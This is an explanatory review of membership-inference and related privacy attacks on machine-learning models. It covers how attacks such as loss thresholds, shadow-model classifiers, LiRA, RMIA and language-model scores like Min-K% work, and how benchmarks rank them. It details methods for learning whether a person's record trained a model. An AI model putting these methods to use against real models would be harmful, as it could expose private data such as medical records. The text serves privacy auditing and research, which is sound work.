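# Comparing privacy attacks on machine-learning models: what large studies show across datasets

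## What is a privacy attack on a trained model, and how is its success measured?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. To train a model, a developer runs it on many example records and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to bring its answers closer to the correct ones. The developer can then publish the model, or let people send it inputs over the internet, while keeping the records private. As *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out, an outsider who has only the model must mount a privacy attack to infer anything about those records.

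The output of a query depends on the type of model. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes that is widely used in this field. For each picture, a classifier trained on it returns ten probabilities that add up to 1, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

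Training lowers a model's loss, which for most classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. The developer lowers the loss only on the training records and hopes that the improvement carries over to new ones. Some of the improvement comes from learning general patterns, which do carry over, and some from memorising individual records, which does not help with other people's data. Neural networks are very good at memorising. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which standard networks learned entirely random labels, where there was no pattern to find.

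A model often makes more confident predictions on records it was trained on than on similar records it wasn't. This effect is usually summarised by the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on held-out test data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that overfitting, a large gap in performance between training data and new data, is enough to let an attacker tell which records were used in training. They also proved that overfitting isn't necessary, although their counterexample is a training procedure deliberately designed to leak information.

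### The families of attack

In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants to know whether the target model (the model under attack) trained on it. If it did, the record is a member; if not, a non-member. Revealing membership can be harmful even though the attacker already has the record. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a hospital that trains a model only on patients with a certain disease. Learning that someone's record was in the training set then reveals that the person has the disease. The harm depends on the data, and learning whether a model trained on a particular public photograph of a truck reveals nothing private.

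Other attacks try to recover the content of data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and tries to infer the rest, such as a genetic trait from the remainder of a medical file. In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct the kind of input that would produce them, such as a typical face for one class of a face recogniser. The two terms overlap in practice. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, treat them as synonyms, whereas Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), separate them by whose data is at risk, which is members of the training set in attribute inference and anyone in the population in model inversion.

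Suppose a model has correctly learned that a visible trait is correlated with a genetic predisposition. Anyone can then use the model to guess whether a stranger has that predisposition, even if the developer never used the stranger's data. Shokri and colleagues argue that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent this, because the correlation holds across the population. They therefore count as leakage only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

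Reconstruction attacks try to recover whole training records. In the set-up most favourable to the attacker, which theorists use to study the worst case, the attacker knows every training record except one and tries to recover the last. Researchers describe reconstruction attacks on language models as extracting training text. An attacker may look for any memorised passage or for a specific one. Experimenters often plant the target in the training data themselves, for example a sentence giving a made-up four-digit PIN, and test whether they can get the model to complete it.

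Property inference attacks try to learn something about the training set as a whole, such as what fraction of the people in it have some sensitive characteristic. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on logs from bitcoin-mining machines. By attacking the classifier, someone could learn whether the machines had been patched against two well-known processor flaws.

In model stealing, also called model extraction, an attacker queries a model to build a copy of it. The attack harms the model's owner rather than the people in the data. It is grouped with privacy attacks mainly because an attacker with a good copy can take as long as they like to attack the training data.

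### Membership inference as a game

Researchers make the membership question precise by borrowing the idea of a game from cryptography, in which a challenger sets up the system and an attacker tries to beat it. The following is one version from Salem and colleagues.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population, leaving one place empty.
2. The challenger draws two more records from the same population, X and Y, and flips a fair coin.
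3. On heads X takes the empty place, and on tails Y does. The challenger trains the model.
4. The attacker receives the model and record X, and guesses how the coin fell.

A coin flip alone decides whether X goes into the training data, so an attacker who ignores the model will be right half the time, and any success above that must come from the model.

Small changes to the rules can let an attacker succeed without using the model. Carlini and colleagues train the model first, then flip a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh one that is guaranteed not to be in the training set. Suppose half of all draws from the population produce the same record. The training set will almost certainly contain that record, so it can never appear as a non-member. An attacker who flags only that record will catch about half the members with no false alarms. Repetition on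 that scale is rare, but a milder form of the problem arises whenever members and non-members differ in some way unrelated to training.

The result also depends on who chooses X. The game measures the risk to a typical record if X is chosen at random, and the worst case if the attacker chooses it. An attacker would naturally choose a picture so unusual that the model would get it wrong unless it had trained on it, or a similarly odd record. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) defines separate games for an average model and record, for one fixed model, for one fixed record, and for the worst case. Membership results from two papers may therefore come from different games.

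### What the attacker can see

With query-only access, usually called black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and read the outputs. Some services return a probability for every label, while others return only the predicted label. Language-model services also differ in whether they return word probabilities along with the text. With white-box access, the attacker also has the parameters, and can run the model privately and inspect its internal calculations. Attackers normally have this access when the developer publishes the weights or installs the model on customers' devices. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters.

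Hu and colleagues consider an attack more dangerous if it succeeds with weaker access to the model, because more people can mount it. Most published membership attacks need no access beyond querying the model, but many also assume that the attacker has data resembling the private training set. The attacker uses this data to train shadow models, which are imitations of the target whose training records the attacker knows.

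### Counting hits and false alarms

Most attacks give every record a score and flag the records above some threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Several measures of an attack's success are calculated from these two rates.

- Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, or (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2. Guessing gives 50%.
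- Attacker advantage is TPR − FPR, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1.
- The AUC is the area under the curve traced by plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked member scores higher than a randomly picked non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- TPR at low FPR fixes a strict limit on false alarms, often 0.1%, and reports how many members the attack still catches.

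The first three reward being slightly right about many records. Take a test on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and two invented attacks.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 6,000 | 300 |
| Non-members flagged | 4,000 | 3 |
| TPR | 60% | 3% |
| FPR | 40% | 0.03% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 51.5% |
| Advantage | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 99% |

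A scores much higher than B on accuracy and advantage. But someone flagged by A could reasonably doubt the result, because four in ten of A's flags are wrong, while B identifies 300 members almost beyond doubt. The share of flags that are right, called precision, also depends on the share of members among the records tested, which is half here. If A gives only a yes or no, its user can lower the false-positive rate to 0.1% only by keeping a random 1 in 400 of its flags, which leaves about 15 members and 10 non-members. A's true-positive rate is then 0.15%, compared with at least 3% for B under the same limit.

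Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, using standard precautions against overfitting, and tried the simplest attack, which flags records with low loss as members. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack labeled members, only 48% were members, whereas all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members, as it predicted. The attack was good at detecting non-members, which its balanced accuracy did not show. In their comparison, an older attack with only 53.5% accuracy did better at low false-positive rates.

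The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate has become the usual headline measure. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define a model's overall risk. For language models, *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) similarly argues against accuracy and AUC, because members and non-members can have almost the same average loss but differ sharply at the extremes, where memorised records sit.

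This measure doesn't suit every purpose. A copyright holder searching a suspect model for infringed works may prefer a hundred false leads to missing one work. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the share of non-members an attack can rule out while missing almost no members. Salem and colleagues still use advantage in their theoretical work because it is easy to interpret and connects directly to formal privacy guarantees.

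### Differential privacy

The main such guarantee is differential privacy, a property of the training procedure, not of any one model. It requires that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training, which reduces accuracy. If the outcome is "the attacker flags this record", the requirement becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ for every attack. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack can catch more than about 0.27% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The same inequality can be used to audit a training procedure, because an attack's measured rates set a lower bound on ε. Attack A's rates rule out only values of ε below about 0.4, whereas attack B's ratio of 100 to 1 would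 rule out any ε below about 4.6, setting aside the sampling error in a count of three false alarms. Attack B is therefore much stronger evidence of leakage, despite its lower accuracy. In practice ε can be large. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that the 2020 US Census release used 19.61, for which e^ε is about 330 million, so the formal guarantee to any one person is very weak. Differential privacy also gives no guarantee against model stealing, and NIST cites negative results for its use against property inference.

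### What a comparison adds

A paper that proposes a new attack normally compares it with a few older ones, using datasets, models and metrics its authors chose. The results may be accurate but not hold in other settings. *SoK*, a benchmark paper by Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), gives an example in which the better of two attacks depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, an attack that trains a neural network to recognise members had an advantage of 34.51%, against 32.77% for a much simpler attack that uses only the predicted label. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures divided into 100 classes, the simpler attack had the higher advantage, 70.6% against 58.54%.

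A comparative study runs all the attacks under one protocol, on many datasets, and reports the same metrics for each. Niu and colleagues ran 15 attacks in 588 scenarios built from seven datasets. Reviews apply a common standard to published attacks without rerunning them. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) judged well-known attacks against one fixed list of conditions, such as whether the attack works on a model that isn't badly overfitted.

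A shared protocol must also settle what each attacker is allowed to know. Chen and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had often mixed attacks that assume no knowledge of who the members are with attacks whose settings could be tuned using the true answers. Such tuning is reasonable for a developer checking a model before release, but not for an outsider. Chen and colleagues built a version of each attack for both situations, so that they compared attacks only with others given the same information.

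## How do the compared membership attacks work?

Chen and colleagues break every membership attack into three parts: a signal taken from the target's outputs, some auxiliary knowledge, and a rule that uses the signal to decide whether a record was in the training data. The signal is nearly always a measure of the target's confidence in the record's correct label. To interpret it, the attacker needs to know how much confidence to expect on a record the target never trained on. An attacker who has similar data and knows the training procedure can find out by training their own models, while one who has only the target's outputs has to guess.

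### Attacks that use only the target's answers

The simplest attack flags a record as a member if the target model classifies it correctly. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, include it among their benchmark attacks. Its true-positive rate is the target's training accuracy and its false-positive rate is the test accuracy, so its balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the generalisation gap. One of Song and Mittal's targets, a classifier of shopping records, had a training accuracy of 99.8% and a test accuracy of 80.9%, and the attack's balanced accuracy was 59.5%.

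The next step up is the attack that Yeom and colleagues studied, which labels a record a member if its loss falls below a single threshold. To hold the false-positive rate at, say, 1%, the attacker collects records they know are not members and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them have a lower loss. The attack needs no extra models, but it treats every record as equally hard. A clear picture of a common object gets a low loss whether or not the target trained on it, so the records with the lowest losses include both members and easy non-members. For this reason, the attack found no members at a strict false-positive rate in the CIFAR-10 test by Carlini and colleagues.

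Merlin is one of two other attacks that try to learn more from the same access. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) tests this attack, which adds a little random noise to the record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises. Training pushes a member's loss towards a low point, so noise should usually raise it, while a non-member's loss is about as likely to fall as to rise. On shopping data, close to 93% of the records Merlin flagged as members at its best setting were members, against under 74% for the loss threshold. Carlini and colleagues found no such benefit on CIFAR images at low false-positive rates.

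BlindMI, introduced in *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2021), works even when the attacker doesn't know the record's correct label. The attacker first creates non-members, for example by running an edge-detection filter over ordinary pictures. The attacker then collects the target model's outputs on these non-members in one set and its outputs on the suspect records in another, and moves one suspect's output at a time into the non-member set. If the distance between the sets grows, the attacker classifies the suspect as a non-member and leaves its output there; if the distance shrinks, the attacker classifies it as a member. The process repeats until no move increases the distance.

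### One threshold per record: quantile regression

An attacker with a pool of known non-members can set a threshold for each record instead of using a single one. In *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023) train one extra model to predict this threshold, which is the score that only a small share α of similar non-members would exceed. The score is the target model's raw output for the correct label minus its highest raw output for any wrong label.

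The extra model learns by minimising the pinball loss. For a predicted threshold q and an actual score s, this is the larger of α(q − s) and (1 − α)(s − q). With α at 1%, a threshold one unit too low is penalised 99 times as much as one that is one unit too high, so training moves the threshold towards the level that 1% of scores exceed. The attacker flags a record if its score reaches the threshold predicted for it. The false-positive rate is then α, to the extent that the extra model predicts well.

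The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture or how the developer trained it. But "one model" somewhat understates the training required. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) point out in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* that the attacker has to train several versions to tune the settings, and needs a separate model for each false-positive rate. Bertran and colleagues found that the method performed worse than shadow-model attacks on CIFAR-10, where there are fewer records to learn from.

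### The shadow-model classifier

Shokri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict membership. The attacker can't get labelled examples from the target model, because the records it was trained on are secret, but can get them from shadow models.

1. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training set and trains several shadow models on samples of it, with the same algorithm or through the same commercial service.
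2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and labels the outputs "in", then queries it with an equal number of fresh records and labels those outputs "out".
3. The attacker sorts the outputs by the records' correct class and trains one attack classifier per class to tell "in" from "out".
4. The attacker queries the target with the suspect record and passes the list of probabilities to the attack classifier for that record's class.

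Using a separate classifier for each class helps because the target's probabilities differ between classes. The number of shadow models ranged from 10 for hospital records to 100 for the CIFAR datasets.

Shokri and colleagues described three ways to get the data for the first step. The attacker may have a noisy version of the real data, which they simulated by flipping 10% or 20% of the yes-or-no entries in each record. The attacker may know only summary statistics, such as how many people buy each product, and draw each entry separately from those. An attacker with neither can build records using the target itself, by starting with a random record, changing a few entries at a time, and keeping any change that raises the target's confidence in the chosen class. Against a shopping-record model trained on Google's service, the attack reached 90% accuracy with data built this way, compared with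 94% otherwise. The search is much less likely to work for high-resolution pictures, because random changes rarely produce one that the target classifies with confidence.

Song and Mittal argued that a badly tuned attack classifier can make a leaky model look safe. They replaced the classifier with simple scores and thresholds tuned on a single shadow model. The thresholds differ by class, because a target may be more confident about some classes than others. On a model trained on Texas hospital records, class-specific thresholds raised the accuracy of a plain confidence attack from 64.7% to 67.8%.

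One of their scores repairs an older idea. Entropy measures how spread out the target's probabilities are, and it is usually low for members. But it ignores the correct answer, so a confident mistake scores the same as a confident success. Song and Mittal's modified entropy is

−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ p_i log(1 − p_i)

where p_y is the probability of the correct label and the sum runs over all the wrong labels i. Take a target with three classes that returns 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The ordinary entropy is 0.11 whichever label is correct. The modified entropy is 0.0006 if the first label is correct and about 8.4 if the second is, and only the low value suggests membership.

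An attacker who has the target model's parameters can also compute how the record's loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and feed those numbers to the attack classifier. Song and Mittal found that this improved little on their simple scores. On CIFAR-100, attack accuracy was 74.3% with the parameters and 73.7% with class-specific confidence thresholds.

### LiRA

A class can contain both easy and hard records, so a single threshold per class still doesn't suit every record. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each picture, they compared the losses of the models that had trained on it (IN models) with the losses of those that hadn't (OUT models). The two sets of losses were well separated for some pictures and overlapped for others.

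Some attacks already used this. Difficulty calibration subtracts the OUT models' average loss on a record from the target's loss, but it doesn't account for how much the OUT models vary. Attack-R, from *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, computes the share of OUT models that are less confident than the target on the record. It cannot reach a false-positive rate below one divided by the number of OUT models, so even 256 models are too few for 0.1%.

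The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) overcomes both limits by fitting a curve to each group. The online version works as follows for one record.

1. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of suitable data, with the record in half of the samples.
2. For each model the attacker notes the confidence p in the correct label and rescales it to log(p / (1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to the IN values and another to the OUT values, which takes two means and two variances.
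4. The attacker rescales the target's confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the IN curve at that point by the height of the OUT curve.
5. The attacker flags the record if this ratio is above a threshold.

The rescaling matters because raw confidence lies between 0 and 1 and clusters near the ends, so a normal distribution fits it badly. It fits the loss badly too. The rescaled value can be any number, and its distribution was roughly normal in Carlini and colleagues' experiments.

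Suppose the target gives a record 98% confidence, which rescales to log(0.98 / 0.02), or 3.89. The IN models average 4 on this record and the OUT models average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. At 3.89, the height of the IN curve is 0.397 and that of the OUT curve is 0.0061. The ratio is the IN height divided by the OUT height, so the target's answer is about 65 times more likely if it trained on the record than if it didn't. An easier record might have the same confidence and standard deviations, but an IN mean of 4.1 and an OUT mean of 3.9. The ratio is then about 1, and the high confidence is little evidence that the target trained on the record, because almost any model would be that confident.

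The reason for using a ratio is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from statistics. Among all tests with a given false-positive rate, the one with the highest true-positive rate flags the outcomes with the largest likelihood ratio. Each outcome the attacker flags can add to both rates, and the ratio is how much it adds to the true-positive rate per unit added to the false-positive rate. The attacker therefore does best by flagging the outcomes with the highest ratios first, until the false-positive rate reaches its limit.

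The lemma applies to the true distributions, but the attacker only has estimates. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) state in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* that LiRA is the optimal attack when the shadow models' values are normally distributed. Even then, it is optimal only among tests that use this one number, not among all attacks on the target. Tobaben and colleagues also calculated that with unlimited shadow models and equal spreads, LiRA's success rate on a record depends only on the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. For the first record above, the distance is 3, which gives a true-positive rate of about 46% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the easier record, the distance is 0.2 and the true-positive rate is about 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

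Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part of the attack contributes on CIFAR-10, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With a separate loss threshold for each record, halfway between its IN and OUT averages, instead of a single threshold for all records, the attack caught 1.7% of members. Rescaling the confidence raised this to 1.9%, and fitting the two normal distributions raised it to 5.6%. Also querying the target with flipped and slightly shifted copies of the picture raised it to 8.4%, because the developer had used such copies in training.

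In the online version, the attacker must know the suspect record before training the IN models, and must train new models for each new batch of suspect records. In the offline version, the attacker trains only OUT models, and only once, then measures how unusual the target's confidence is for a non-member. The score is the probability that a value drawn from the OUT distribution would be lower than the target's confidence. In the example, it is 0.998 for the first record and about 0.5 for the easier one. Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline version identified at most 20% fewer members than the online one at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues reran the published offline code and got much weaker results.

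Both versions need a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets and 64 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures. They chose the training samples so that each record was in exactly half of them, which let them reuse the same models for every record. Using more than 64 models brought diminishing gains, but the attack quickly got worse with fewer, because a variance is hard to estimate from a few values. With few models, it works better to estimate one variance for all records and separate means for each record.

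### Getting by with fewer models

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) for an attacker who can afford only one or two shadow models, which they call reference models. LiRA compares a world in which the target trained on record x with an average world in which it didn't. In RMIA, the attacker compares x with many specific alternatives, each a record z from the same population that might have been in the training set instead. The comparison for one pair is

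[Pr(x | target) / Pr(x)] ÷ [Pr(z | target) / Pr(z)]

where Pr(x | target) is the target's confidence in x's correct label and Pr(x) is the average confidence of the shadow models. Each bracket measures how much better the target does on a record than comparable models do. The score for x is the share of alternatives for which the result reaches a set value γ, and the attacker flags x if the share is high enough. With γ at 1, flagging records that beat 99% of the alternatives gives an expected false-positive rate of 1%.

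Pr(x) should be an average that gives IN and OUT models equal weight. In the offline version, the attacker has only OUT models and estimates this average as ½ × [(1 + a) × (OUT average) + (1 − a)]. The attacker sets the constant a by running a trial attack on one of its own models, which gave 0.3 for CIFAR-10. With a = 0.3, if the target's confidence is 0.98 and the OUT models average 0.60, the estimate is 0.74 and the target's confidence is 1.32 times the estimate. If the OUT models average 0.97, the estimate is 0.98, the same as the target's confidence.

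The attacker needs only an average for each record and doesn't have to fit a variance. The alternatives show how large an advantage must be to be meaningful, and about 2,500 of them did nearly as well as 25,000 on CIFAR-10. Using one shadow model instead of 127 lowered the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.69, but it reduced the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01% from 4.2% to 1.2%.

*Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack, IMIA, that trains ten models to copy the target. Ordinary shadow models are trained without using the target and vary a good deal from one to the next, so the attacker needs many of them to average out the variation. In IMIA, each copy first learns, over 100 passes through the attacker's data, to reproduce the target's probabilities, with extra weight on the correct label and the strongest wrong one. It then serves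 as an OUT model. Next, the attacker trains it in the ordinary way for 20 more passes on 100 chosen records from each class, and it becomes an IN model for those records. To test a suspect record, the attacker uses the chosen records of the same class to estimate what its IN value would be.

The score is the squared distance from the target's rescaled confidence to the OUT mean, minus the squared distance to the IN mean. This is another form of LiRA's ratio, assuming both spreads are equal. For the first record in the LiRA example, the score is 8.35. With a standard deviation of 1, raising e to half that score gives 65, the same ratio LiRA gave.

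Du and colleagues timed the offline versions on a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip.

| Attack | Extra models trained | Hours, MNIST (handwritten digits) | Hours, CIFAR-10 | Hours, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 256 | 14.3 | 142.3 | 284.6 |
| RMIA | 128 | 9.3 | 79.8 | 156.5 |
| IMIA | 10 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 13.4 |

IMIA takes under 5% of LiRA's time, almost entirely because it trains ten models for 120 passes each, which is 4.7% of the training needed for LiRA's 256 models at 100 passes each. The RMIA figure is for 128 models, so an attacker who used only one or two would need far less time. The table also doesn't reflect that LiRA's offline shadow models can be reused against any number of targets trained in the same way, whereas IMIA's copies work for only one target and the attacker has to train new ones for the next.

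### Scores for language models

Most attackers cannot afford to train even one shadow model of a large language model, so they usually compute scores from the probability that the target model assigns to each token of the suspect text.

The simplest score is again the loss, averaged over the tokens, but it mostly reflects how predictable the text is. When Carlini and colleagues trained a small language model on half of a million Wikipedia sentences, the loss threshold did no better than guessing. The other common scores are meant to correct for predictability without training anything.

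One correction divides the loss by the text's compressed size, usually measured with zlib. Repetitive text gets a low loss from any competent model, but it also compresses well, so the division offsets its low loss. For example, a 100-token passage that repeats a slogan might have a total loss of 50 and compress to 40 bytes, while 100 tokens of ordinary prose might have a loss of 200 and compress to 300 bytes. The slogan has the lower loss, but the prose has the lower ratio (0.67 against 1.25), so the attack rates the prose as more likely to be training data. Compression only detects repetition, so the division does not correct for the low loss of a famous sentence with no repeated phrases.

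Another score, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least likely tokens. An unseen passage usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, such as a name or an odd turn of phrase, while a memorised passage contains fewer. The attacker averages the log probabilities of, say, the least likely 20% of tokens, which is two tokens in a ten-token sentence. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the average is −3.5. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, it is −1.4, which suggests membership. The other eight tokens, which may be easy for any model to predict, don't affect the score.

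Neighbourhood comparison comes closest to the idea behind LiRA. The attacker uses a second, smaller language model to swap a few words and produce perhaps dozens of reworded versions of the text. These neighbours are almost certainly not in the training data and are about as hard to predict as the original, so their average loss estimates what the original's loss would be if the target had never trained on it. The attacker flags the text if its own loss is well below that average. The method needs dozens of extra queries per text and no training, but it depends on good rewording. Clumsy substitutions raise the neighbours' loss, which can make a well-written text look like a member even if the target never trained on it.

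## Which membership attack is strongest, and why do benchmarks disagree?

Several large studies have compared the attacks described above, and they mostly disagree on which is strongest. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers widely regard LiRA as the best attack that only queries the target for identifying as many members as possible with almost no false alarms. Yet in the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, LiRA performed much worse than a simple threshold on the target's confidence. The two results are compatible once the details of each experiment are taken into account.

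### Early comparisons

Song and Mittal set the early pattern of comparing attacks by accuracy, and found well-tuned thresholds more accurate than a trained classifier. *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) also used accuracy but tested more broadly, covering nine attacks, not including LiRA, along with six defences, six image datasets and four network architectures.

Each target was trained on only 10,000 images. Without a defence, the targets reached 100% accuracy on their training data but averaged only 69.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, 32.5% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on an 80-class scene dataset. The best attack was a classifier trained on the target's probabilities and whether its prediction was correct. It averaged 82.5% on CIFAR-10, against 65.3% for the attack that flags every correctly classified record. But it was only slightly ahead of the better threshold attacks. On a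 40-class scene dataset, for example, it scored 96.8%, against 96.5% for a confidence threshold and 96.4% for modified entropy. When a target has memorised all its training data and does badly on everything else, almost any sensible use of its confidence will work, so the order of the top attacks means little.

He and colleagues also found that the attacker's shadow models need not match the target closely. When the target was a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) trained on CIFAR-100, attack accuracy was 98.2% with shadow data from CIFAR-100 and 98.3% with shadow data collected from the internet. This is good evidence that a close match is unnecessary for the attacks they ran, on targets this overfitted. It is much weaker evidence for LiRA, which depends on estimating how confident a properly trained model would be on each record.

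The defences affected the ranking too. MemGuard adds noise to the probabilities the target returns without changing the predicted label, so it weakens attacks that read the probabilities and does nothing against attacks that read only the label. He and colleagues judged MixupMMD the best of the five purpose-built defences. It trains on blended pictures and penalises differences between the model's outputs on training data and on other data. MixupMMD cut the best attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 83% to 72.2%, but average test accuracy fell from 69.3% to 50.8%. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give slightly less certain answers, increased leakage on almost every dataset. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the pictures, reduced the attacks' success and improved the target's test accuracy.

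### MIBench and its 83 conflicts

Niu and colleagues built their benchmark, MIBench, because published comparisons contradicted one another. (An unrelated benchmark for model inversion has the same name.) They suspected that the choice of test records was to blame. For each dataset they therefore constructed 84 test scenarios, which differed in four respects:

- how far apart the target's outputs were for records it was confident about and records it wasn't;
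- how those distances were distributed;
- how much the distance between the test set and a set of known non-members changed when one record moved across;
- what share of the records an attack could decline to judge.

Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported 83 conflicting comparisons in the journal version, *Comparing Different Membership Inference Attacks With a Comprehensive Benchmark*. The preprint lists them as 83 different pairs of attacks, each with one scenario where the first attack wins and another where the second does. Fifteen attacks make 105 possible pairs, so about four in five changed order somewhere. The authors attributed 41% of the conflicts to the distance between records, 37% to the distance from known non-members, 19% to the share of records left unjudged and 2% to the distribution of distances.

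This is strong evidence that a ranking from one test set may not carry over to another. The explanation based on distances is weaker, because Niu and colleagues calculated the distances from the target's own outputs, which the attacks also use. Members tend to get confident answers, so choosing records with a wide spread between confident and unconfident outputs probably makes the attacks easier, and it is not very surprising that they did better at larger distances. The list of conflicts also gives only the order of each pair, not the margin, so some reversals may be between attacks that performed almost equally well.

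MIBench also shows that the ranking of attacks depends on the metric. In three CIFAR-100 scenarios that differed only in the distribution of distances, LiRA's accuracy was 53.5%, 45.6% and 49.9%, about the same as guessing, while the loss threshold's was 98.5%, 98.1% and 80.4%. But when false positives were limited to 0.01%, the loss threshold identified no members in any scenario, and LiRA ranked first once and second twice.

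Even these low-false-positive results should be interpreted with care. The CIFAR-100 test sets had 2,000 records, half of them non-members. A false-positive limit of 0.01% works out to 0.1 of the 1,000 non-members, so it allows no false alarms, and one unusual non-member can determine an attack's score. LiRA was also at a disadvantage because, for attacks that only query the target, Niu and colleagues chose the shadow model's architecture at random and trained it for anywhere from a fifth as long as the target to twice as long. Such shadow models are a poor guide to how the target should behave on a record. This may explain why LiRA's accuracy was at chance, though Niu and colleagues did not test matched shadow models.

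### One baseline, two kinds of attacker

Chen and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and changed one part of the set-up at a time: the data, the architecture, the training algorithm, or what happened to the model after training. They split the source data into two non-overlapping parts, one for the target model and one for the attacker. Attacks that needed shadow models used five, each trained on a random 80% of the attacker's data.

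They ran the attacks in two modes. In audit mode, the attacker tunes the threshold on the true answers. In attack mode, the attacker must choose the threshold on the shadow models and hope that it also suits the target. The table gives results for seven attacks on the baseline. The last column is also from audit mode.

| Attack | Accuracy, audit mode | Accuracy, attack mode | Members caught at 0.1% FPR |
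|---|---|---|---|
| Modified entropy | 81.97% | 80.25% | 8.92% |
| Confidence | 81.90% | 80.30% | 8.68% |
| Entropy | 80.65% | 78.49% | 8.47% |
| Quantile regression | 80.53% | 80.53% | 0.24% |
| RMIA | 75.26% | 74.25% | 9.44% |
| LiRA | 74.15% | 67.45% | 2.50% |
| Merlin | 56.51% | 56.36% | 1.53% |

The top three attacks are the class-specific thresholds that Song and Mittal recommended. LiRA does worse than all three, both on accuracy and at the strict false-positive rate that Carlini and colleagues designed it for.

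A trivial attack that flags every record the target classified correctly would have a balanced accuracy of 68.8% here, because the target's training accuracy was 99.98% and its test accuracy 62.34%. LiRA in attack mode scored slightly lower, and the original shadow-model classifier of Shokri and colleagues scored 63.0% in audit mode. An earlier study by He and colleagues tested the same kind of classifier on CIFAR-100 and got 95.3%, where the trivial attack got 83.8%. That study's targets were more overfitted, which explains why both scores are higher, but not why the classifier scored 11 points above the trivial attack there and 6 points below it here. The most likely cause is how each team built and tuned the classifier, a weakness that Song and Mittal had warned about.

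Quantile regression did no worse in attack mode than in audit mode on the baseline, presumably because it learns its thresholds from known non-members and has little left to tune. In attack mode it came first in four of the six set-ups for which Chen and colleagues compared the two modes, by between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points, although they concluded that it consistently outperforms the other methods in that mode. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy fell from 57.3% in audit mode to 51.1% in attack mode, the lowest of the seven attacks, while RMIA led with 60.3%. RMIA also led against a small four-layer network.

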